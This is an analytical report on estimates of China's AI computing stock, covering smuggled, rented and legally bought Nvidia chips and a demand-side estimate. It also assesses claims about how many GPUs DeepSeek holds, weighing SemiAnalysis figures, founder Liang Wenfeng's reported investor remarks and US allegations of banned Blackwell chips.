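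Later evidence suggests higher figures. According to SemiAnalysis's data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). Epoch AI estimates that a working H100 and its share of the server equipment draw about 1,470 watts, and a B200 about 2,080. On that basis, 1.5 gigawatts would be 1.0 million H100e if all the chips were H100s and about 1.8 million if all were B200s. If SemiAnalysis counted only the chips' own power, the totals would be roughly double. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, attributed about 22% of Chinese AI computing to smuggled chips, according to a Korean-language article in iNews24 (Jeong, 2026). The institute expects China's total to reach 4.6 million H100e by the end of 2026, which would put the smuggled part at about one million.

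None of this can be assigned to ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu. Epoch AI says it does not know how much the buyers of smuggled chips overlap with those who buy through official channels.

### Chips rented abroad

Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. ByteDance rents chips from Oracle, so those chips count toward Oracle's total rather than China's. A Chinese firm can therefore greatly expand its computing by renting, without any change in its recorded holdings.

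The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s at a cloud company in Japan. Each B200 has about 2.5 times the computing speed of an H100, so together they are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. That is slightly more than the total for all the chips Tencent bought in 2024, based on Omdia's estimate and assuming they were all H20s.

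ChinaTalk puts the national total of rented computing at about 1.03 million H100 equivalents, with an interval from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It simulated possible sizes for known projects, then scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest unknown was the ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor. The four big American cloud providers would not say what share of their computing serves Chinese companies.

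Cassia King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates upper and lower limits. She estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 are available for anyone to rent, after excluding chips that belong to companies without a cloud business, chips sold to China and capacity set aside for American AI labs. That is the most Chinese firms could be renting. The deals that journalists have reported add up to a lower limit of 670,000 H100e, which she considers closer to the truth.

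The US licence rule of November 2026 may shrink rented capacity, and so may the 51% non-Chinese quota that Nvidia has imposed on the cloud partners that rent out its chips abroad (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). The Institute for Progress had expected rented computing to grow from 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, but its forecast assumed that pre-rule trends would continue.

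Whether estimates count rented and smuggled chips also explains why they differ so much on the Chinese share of world computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) excludes both and gives Chinese companies just over 5%. ChinaTalk includes both and gets more than 12.5%, even though it takes most of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

### Working back from demand

Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk based his estimate on how much computing China's AI services need rather than on chip sales. He estimates that answering users' requests, ranking videos and products, generating video, running surveillance systems and similar work would keep 237,000 H100s running constantly. He assumes that chips serving users work only 55% of the time, because demand drops during quiet hours and some capacity is held spare for peaks. Dividing 237,000 by 0.55 gives 431,000 H100e.

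For training, he starts from the 2.788 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raises the number by half, assuming that Chinese labs understate how much computing they use. He then estimates how many training runs other Chinese developers do in a year, and reaches 298 million H100e-hours for the country. If a training chip is active four months a year at 80% utilisation, it supplies 2,336 hours, so the work needs about 128,000 H100e. Adding the inference chips brings the total to roughly 558,000 H100e.

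Corvino treats 558,000 H100e as the minimum China could have. To estimate the whole stock, he assumes that only 20% of the chips China has bought are in use at any time, since many are in transit, awaiting installation or held in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives a total of 2.8 million H100e.

Little evidence supports the 20%, which he bases on conversations and the range others have proposed. He considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the estimate between 5.6 million (at 10%) and 1.9 million (at 30%).

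The last step also appears to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 chips already include inference chips waiting for requests and training chips idle between runs. The number at work at a given moment is closer to 271,000, with 237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing that number, instead of 558,000, by Corvino's percentages halves his results.

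| Share of all chips in use | Corvino's result, H100e | Result if idle time counts once, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

Several of the inputs are also guesses. The largest inference category is use by Chinese businesses, at 50,000 H100e, which Corvino sets at 40% of his estimate for the United States. He is least sure of the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems.

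### The two totals of 2.8 million

ChinaTalk's count of chips also came to 2.8 million H100e. Corvino and his colleague Aqib Zakaria say they compared results only after finishing. Zakaria's total consists of 460,000 H100e bought legally, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and 1.03 million rented abroad. Its 90% interval is 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

The match is mostly luck. The demand-side estimate ranges from 1.9 million to 5.6 million, so almost any plausible count of chips would have seemed to agree with it. Corvino could have set the share in use at 15% or 25% with equal justification, which would have given 3.7 million or 2.2 million.

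The two totals also cover different chips. Corvino's 20% applies to chips that China has bought, many of which may be in crates or half-finished data centres. More than a third of Zakaria's total is capacity rented abroad, and without it the total is 1.8 million. The demand calculation still makes a total as low as 200,000 or as high as 20 million H100e very unlikely.

Separate Chinese statistics imply a total well below Zakaria's 1.8 million H100e for chips inside China. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a figure from a Chinese industry conference of 788 exaflops, or billion billion operations a second, by June 2025. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so this is roughly 800,000 H100e. IDC projected 1,037 exaflops for the end of the year, or about 1.05 million H100e. Even that is below the 1.4 million left in Zakaria's estimate after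 removing smuggled chips, which the statistics may omit.

These totals include about 440,000 H100e of legally purchased Nvidia chips inside China and roughly 450,000 to 660,000 H100e of smuggled ones. Adding these gives about 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e for all Nvidia chips in the country at the end of 2025, with most of the uncertainty in the smuggling estimate.

### Whether the company figures fit

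Epoch AI groups all Chinese customers together and leaves a split by company for future work. For American firms, it starts with the share of data-centre revenue that Nvidia has repeatedly attributed to the largest cloud companies, which Epoch AI assumes are American. It divides that share using analysts' estimates and checks the result against the companies' published capital spending. Chinese firms are probably harder to separate because little comparable data exists beyond Omdia's figures for ByteDance and Tencent.

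The national totals still limit which company figures are possible. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery in 2023, about four fifths of the 121,000 that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia ever sold in China. But about 28,000 of those arrived in late 2022, which leaves only 93,000 for 2023, fewer than the four firms are supposed to have received.

The price probably accounts for the difference. Epoch AI's estimate uses about $12,000 per A800, while the four firms paid about $10,000. At the lower price, the same revenue would cover about 112,000 chips in 2023, and the four firms would still have taken about 90% of the supply. A share that large is conceivable for the country's largest internet companies, but it would leave very few A800s for other buyers. It is more likely that the order did not arrive in full, or that Epoch AI counted too few A800s and too many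 H800s.

The orders for 2024 fit much worse, and most of that backlog almost certainly never arrived. It was worth $4 billion to $5 billion, while Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2023 are 9,000 A800s and 20,000 H800s, worth about $700 million. Epoch AI's series stops with the October ban, so it would miss any rushed deliveries afterwards, but these chips brought in only about $5 billion in the whole year they were legal.

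Omdia's estimate of 460,000 chips for ByteDance and Tencent would be 48% of the H20s that Nvidia sold in 2024, which is plausible for the two largest buyers. Epoch AI notes that Omdia's worldwide totals are well below its own and may cover only part of the year. If Omdia stopped counting at the end of September, the two firms would have bought 72% of the 637,000 H20s sold by then, which is harder to believe, though they could also have bought more in the last quarter. Their 460,000 H20s have the computing power of about 69,000 H100e, or 15% of the foreign computing power that China has bought legally.

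The $16 billion of H20 orders for 2025 would have meant about 1.4 million chips at $11,400 each, but Nvidia sold 533,000 that year. ByteDance's reported $12 billion of spending on Nvidia chips is about twice the value of all H20s sold in 2025, so at least half of it must have gone to products other than H20s.

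## How many Nvidia GPUs DeepSeek has

National totals do little to narrow down how many GPUs DeepSeek has. The most quoted claim is that the company had 50,000 H100s in early 2025, which would be only about 5% of the Nvidia computing power in China at the end of that year. DeepSeek has never published a total, but it has described some of its clusters in unusual detail, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently told investors in May 2026 how much computing power it had.

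### What DeepSeek and High-Flyer have disclosed

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI for trading. High-Flyer's first computing cluster had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan, according to Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). The second cost 1 billion yuan and had about 10,000 A100s. High-Flyer bought the A100s in 2021, before the US government restricted them.

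DeepSeek's engineers confirmed the number in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), a paper about the second cluster. The cards are a version of the A100 that plugs into ordinary server slots, and the paper puts the cluster's performance at 80% of that of Nvidia's own A100 servers. By peak speed, 10,000 A100s equal about 3,150 H100e.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3, which it released in December 2024, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s and used 2.788 million GPU-hours. That is equivalent to running the whole cluster for 1,361 hours, or just under 57 days. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of the GPU-hours. The paper's widely quoted cost of $5.576 million is the total GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, not the amount DeepSeek spent on hardware.

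The training run shows that DeepSeek could use at least 2,048 H800s for about 57 days, but not how many other GPUs it owned. Developers also need GPUs for experiments and for serving users, and they rarely commit all of them to one run. A later DeepSeek paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), repeats the figure of 2,048 but gives no total either.

DeepSeek at first published no computing figures for R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025. When Nature published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek reported using 512 H800s at a cost of $294,000. At the same rate of $2 per GPU-hour, that is 147,000 GPU-hours, or about 12 days on 512 chips. The $294,000 excludes the much larger cost of training V3, the model on which R1 was built.

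DeepSeek's most useful disclosure came in early 2025, when it wrote that serving V3 and R1 to users for a day took an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, and 278 at the peak. The average is 1,814 GPUs, which would cost $87,072 a day at $2 per GPU-hour. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* gives a matching daily cost of roughly $87,000.

The 278 servers in use at the peak contained 2,224 H800s, slightly more than the V3 cluster. DeepSeek moved servers between serving and research as demand rose and fell, so adding the two numbers could count the same chips twice. The disclosures therefore put the minimum for DeepSeek and High-Flyer together at 2,224 H800s and 10,000 A100s, or about 5,400 H100e.

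### How 50,000 Hoppers became 50,000 H100s

The figure of 50,000 came from Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis. In November 2024, ChinaTalk published a translation of journalist Lily Yu's interview with Liang. The introduction to the translation gave Patel's best guess as more than "50k Hopper GPUs", which could include many of the much slower H20s.

Two months later Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. He said the company couldn't talk about them because of US export controls. Wang gave no source. That many H100s would have roughly twice the computing power that SemiAnalysis estimated for DeepSeek a week later.

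Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also used the number in an essay that January, but he applied it to a mix of Hopper chips (H100s, H800s and H20s). He credited SemiAnalysis and warned that he could not be certain the report was true. His statement therefore adds no evidence to Patel's, and Wang's may not either.

### SemiAnalysis's estimate

SemiAnalysis published its breakdown on 31 January 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They explicitly rejected the claim that it had 50,000 H100s. If the rest were H20s, the conversion is:

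| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | 24,500 |

This is about half of what "50,000 H100s" implies. High-Flyer's A100s would bring the total to nearly 28,000 H100e. The 50,000 Hoppers do, however, have slightly more total memory bandwidth than 50,000 H100s.

The chip counts come from a commercial model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so most readers can't check them. The free part of the article includes some indirect evidence for the counts. DeepSeek promised access to tens of thousands of GPUs in its job advertisements. Its researchers had also spent months testing new designs, such as a way to reduce the memory a model needs during long conversations, and those experiments would have needed chips beyond those used in the final V3 run.

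Both points make it likely that DeepSeek had more than 2,048 H800s, but neither supports a figure close to 50,000 Hoppers. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s account for much of what was advertised and could have run many of the experiments.

Patel and colleagues also argued that DeepSeek left the computing figures out of the R1 paper because they would reveal a larger stock of GPUs. DeepSeek later disclosed that it used 512 H800s for R1, a quarter of the number in the V3 cluster. The disclosure may not cover every failed attempt, but it makes the argument much weaker.

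SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. The server figure is roughly consistent with the chip counts. At Epoch AI's prices of $22,000 to $30,000 each, the H800s and H100s would cost $440 million to $600 million. The H20s would add about $370 million at $12,200 each, and High-Flyer's A100 cluster cost about $155 million at the exchange rate of the time. That leaves a believable sum of roughly $500 million to $600 million for the servers and networks around the newer chips.

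However, SemiAnalysis probably calculated the spending from the chip counts, in which case it is not separate evidence for them. Elsewhere in the article, SemiAnalysis is confident only that DeepSeek spent well over $500 million on hardware. Buying 20,000 H800s and H100s at $25,000 each would cost $500 million without any H20s.

The H20s are the least certain part of the count. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "orders for many more" of them, but did not make clear how many had arrived. If none had, the number of Hoppers would fall by 60%, but the total computing power would fall only from 24,500 to 20,000 H100e. That total depends much more on whether DeepSeek had the H800s and H100s.

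Ten thousand H800s would be about 9% of the 116,000 that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in China. That is a large share for a company with about 150 employees, at a time when ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were buying all they could. It is still possible, because High-Flyer had recognised the value of GPUs early and had money to spend. DeepSeek's disclosures account for only 2,224 H800s, less than a quarter of the 10,000.

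The 10,000 H100s are harder to support, because DeepSeek would have had to buy them from smugglers or use them abroad. Patel and colleagues say that the GPUs were in several locations, but in the free part of their report they do not say where the H100s were or who supplied them. In June 2025, after a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, Nvidia replied that its review indicated the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. But Nvidia may not know where a chip goes after a customer resells it. Without the H100s, SemiAnalysis's total falls to 14,500 H100e.

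The estimate also covers both DeepSeek and High-Flyer. According to SemiAnalysis, the two firms shared the chips and used them for trading as well as AI research. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on the number of chips DeepSeek had to itself.

### Liang's figure of 20,000

In July 2026, a transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors spread on Chinese social media. In it, Liang says that DeepSeek has about 20,000 "H-equivalent" cards, that most of them arrived in the past month or two, and that many more machines are to come. He also says that the company had relatively little computing power in 2025. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reported the figure in English.

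News outlets reported Liang's description of DeepSeek's GPU stock in July, but the file dates the meeting to 20 May, according to Huxiu, a Chinese business site that published the text. Huxiu warned that the transcript was made with speech recognition and then tidied with AI, and that the numbers might be wrong. Huxiu's article attributes the 20,000 to DeepSeek, but the page's search description attributes it to the whole of China.

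There is decent evidence that the meeting took place. Institutions that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed the meeting and the transcript's content to China's National Business Daily (Li and Wen, 2026). Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, but its sources said that DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). DeepSeek did not respond to either outlet. No recording is public, so this particular number could still be wrong.

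"H-equivalent" almost certainly means H100-equivalent. If it meant H20s, 20,000 of them would provide only as much computing power as 3,000 H100s, less than the A100s and H800s that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had already disclosed.

Liang's account conflicts with SemiAnalysis's estimate. If more than half of the 20,000 H100e had just arrived, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had 24,500 H100e in January 2025, or nearly 28,000 with the A100s. For both to be right, the stock would have to have shrunk by almost two thirds in fifteen months, when it should have grown.

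Even without the H20s and H100s, SemiAnalysis's estimate includes 10,000 H800s, which alone would exceed what Liang's account allows. Part of the difference may be that Liang counted only the chips assigned to DeepSeek, while SemiAnalysis also counted High-Flyer's. DeepSeek may also have been renting chips in 2025 that it later gave up, although Liang told the investors that it had built all its own clusters.

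Liang had reasons to give a low number. He was raising money to buy chips, and a shortage strengthened his case. Any banned chips DeepSeek held would have been another reason to understate the total, though he spoke fairly openly about buying them in the same meeting. But he knew DeepSeek's stock better than an outside analyst could, and misleading investors about it would have been risky. Unless the transcript is wrong, SemiAnalysis's estimate was probably much too high for DeepSeek alone.

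The figure of 20,000 is out of date. Liang said large batches of machines, nearly all Nvidia's, would arrive in the following months, and DeepSeek closed a $7 billion funding round in June. He told the investors that spending 20 billion yuan on chips in 2026 would be an outstanding result, because so few were available. At the October price of more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, that sum would buy at most about 27,000 H200s. Nobody has published how many chips DeepSeek received.

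Huawei has also allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Liang estimates that four of them match one GB300, an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so the allotment comes to roughly 10,000 H100e. These chips aren't Nvidia GPUs, but they would have increased the computing power DeepSeek had in May by half.

### The allegations about banned chips

Since 2025, US officials have accused DeepSeek of using banned chips. In April of that year, a House committee on China reported that the company used tens of thousands of chips that were under export restrictions at the time of the report. But the US had restricted the H20 only days earlier, and DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally before October 2023, so the committee's wording did not establish that DeepSeek had broken any rule.

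Nvidia answered that DeepSeek's chips complied with the export rules and that forcing the company to use more Chinese technology would help Huawei, according to the Argentine newspaper El Cronista. The Chinese embassy called the committee's claims unfounded.

The claims about Blackwell chips are more serious, because Nvidia has never had permission to sell its data-centre Blackwells to China. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells. It said the smugglers installed the chips in data centres in countries where they were legal, then took the equipment apart after it passed inspection and shipped it to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centres and called the idea farfetched, but added that it would pursue any tip it received.

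In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, which were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official did not explain how the US government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Neither report included shipping records, serial numbers or photographs that outsiders could check. The official's statement is somewhat credible because the US government may have intelligence it can't publish, but anonymous claims of this kind can't be used to count the chips.

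The closest thing to an admission is Liang's remark at the meeting that the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", in ChinaTalk's translation. He may have meant chips that break US export rules, or chips that the Chinese government had told firms not to buy, such as the H20. He did not mention Blackwells or a quantity in the remark.

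The timing of the new deliveries makes the first meaning more plausible. More than 10,000 H100e reached DeepSeek between about March and May 2026, apparently before Nvidia had shipped any of the H200s approved for China. DeepSeek would have needed about 67,000 H20s to match that computing power, roughly an eighth of all H20s sold in 2025. It could instead have bought about 10,000 used H800s from other Chinese firms, or about 4,000 smuggled B200s. Smuggling would be the easiest explanation, but a large purchase inside China is also possible.

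Liang's figure also limits how many Blackwells DeepSeek could have had when the official spoke in February. If DeepSeek had less than 10,000 H100e, and the A100s and H800s it had disclosed made up about 5,400 of that, its other chips came to no more than 4,600 H100e. That is equivalent to about 1,800 B200s, which would have more than twice the computing speed of the cluster that trained V3. DeepSeek could therefore have trained a new model on Blackwells and still had as little computing power as Liang described.
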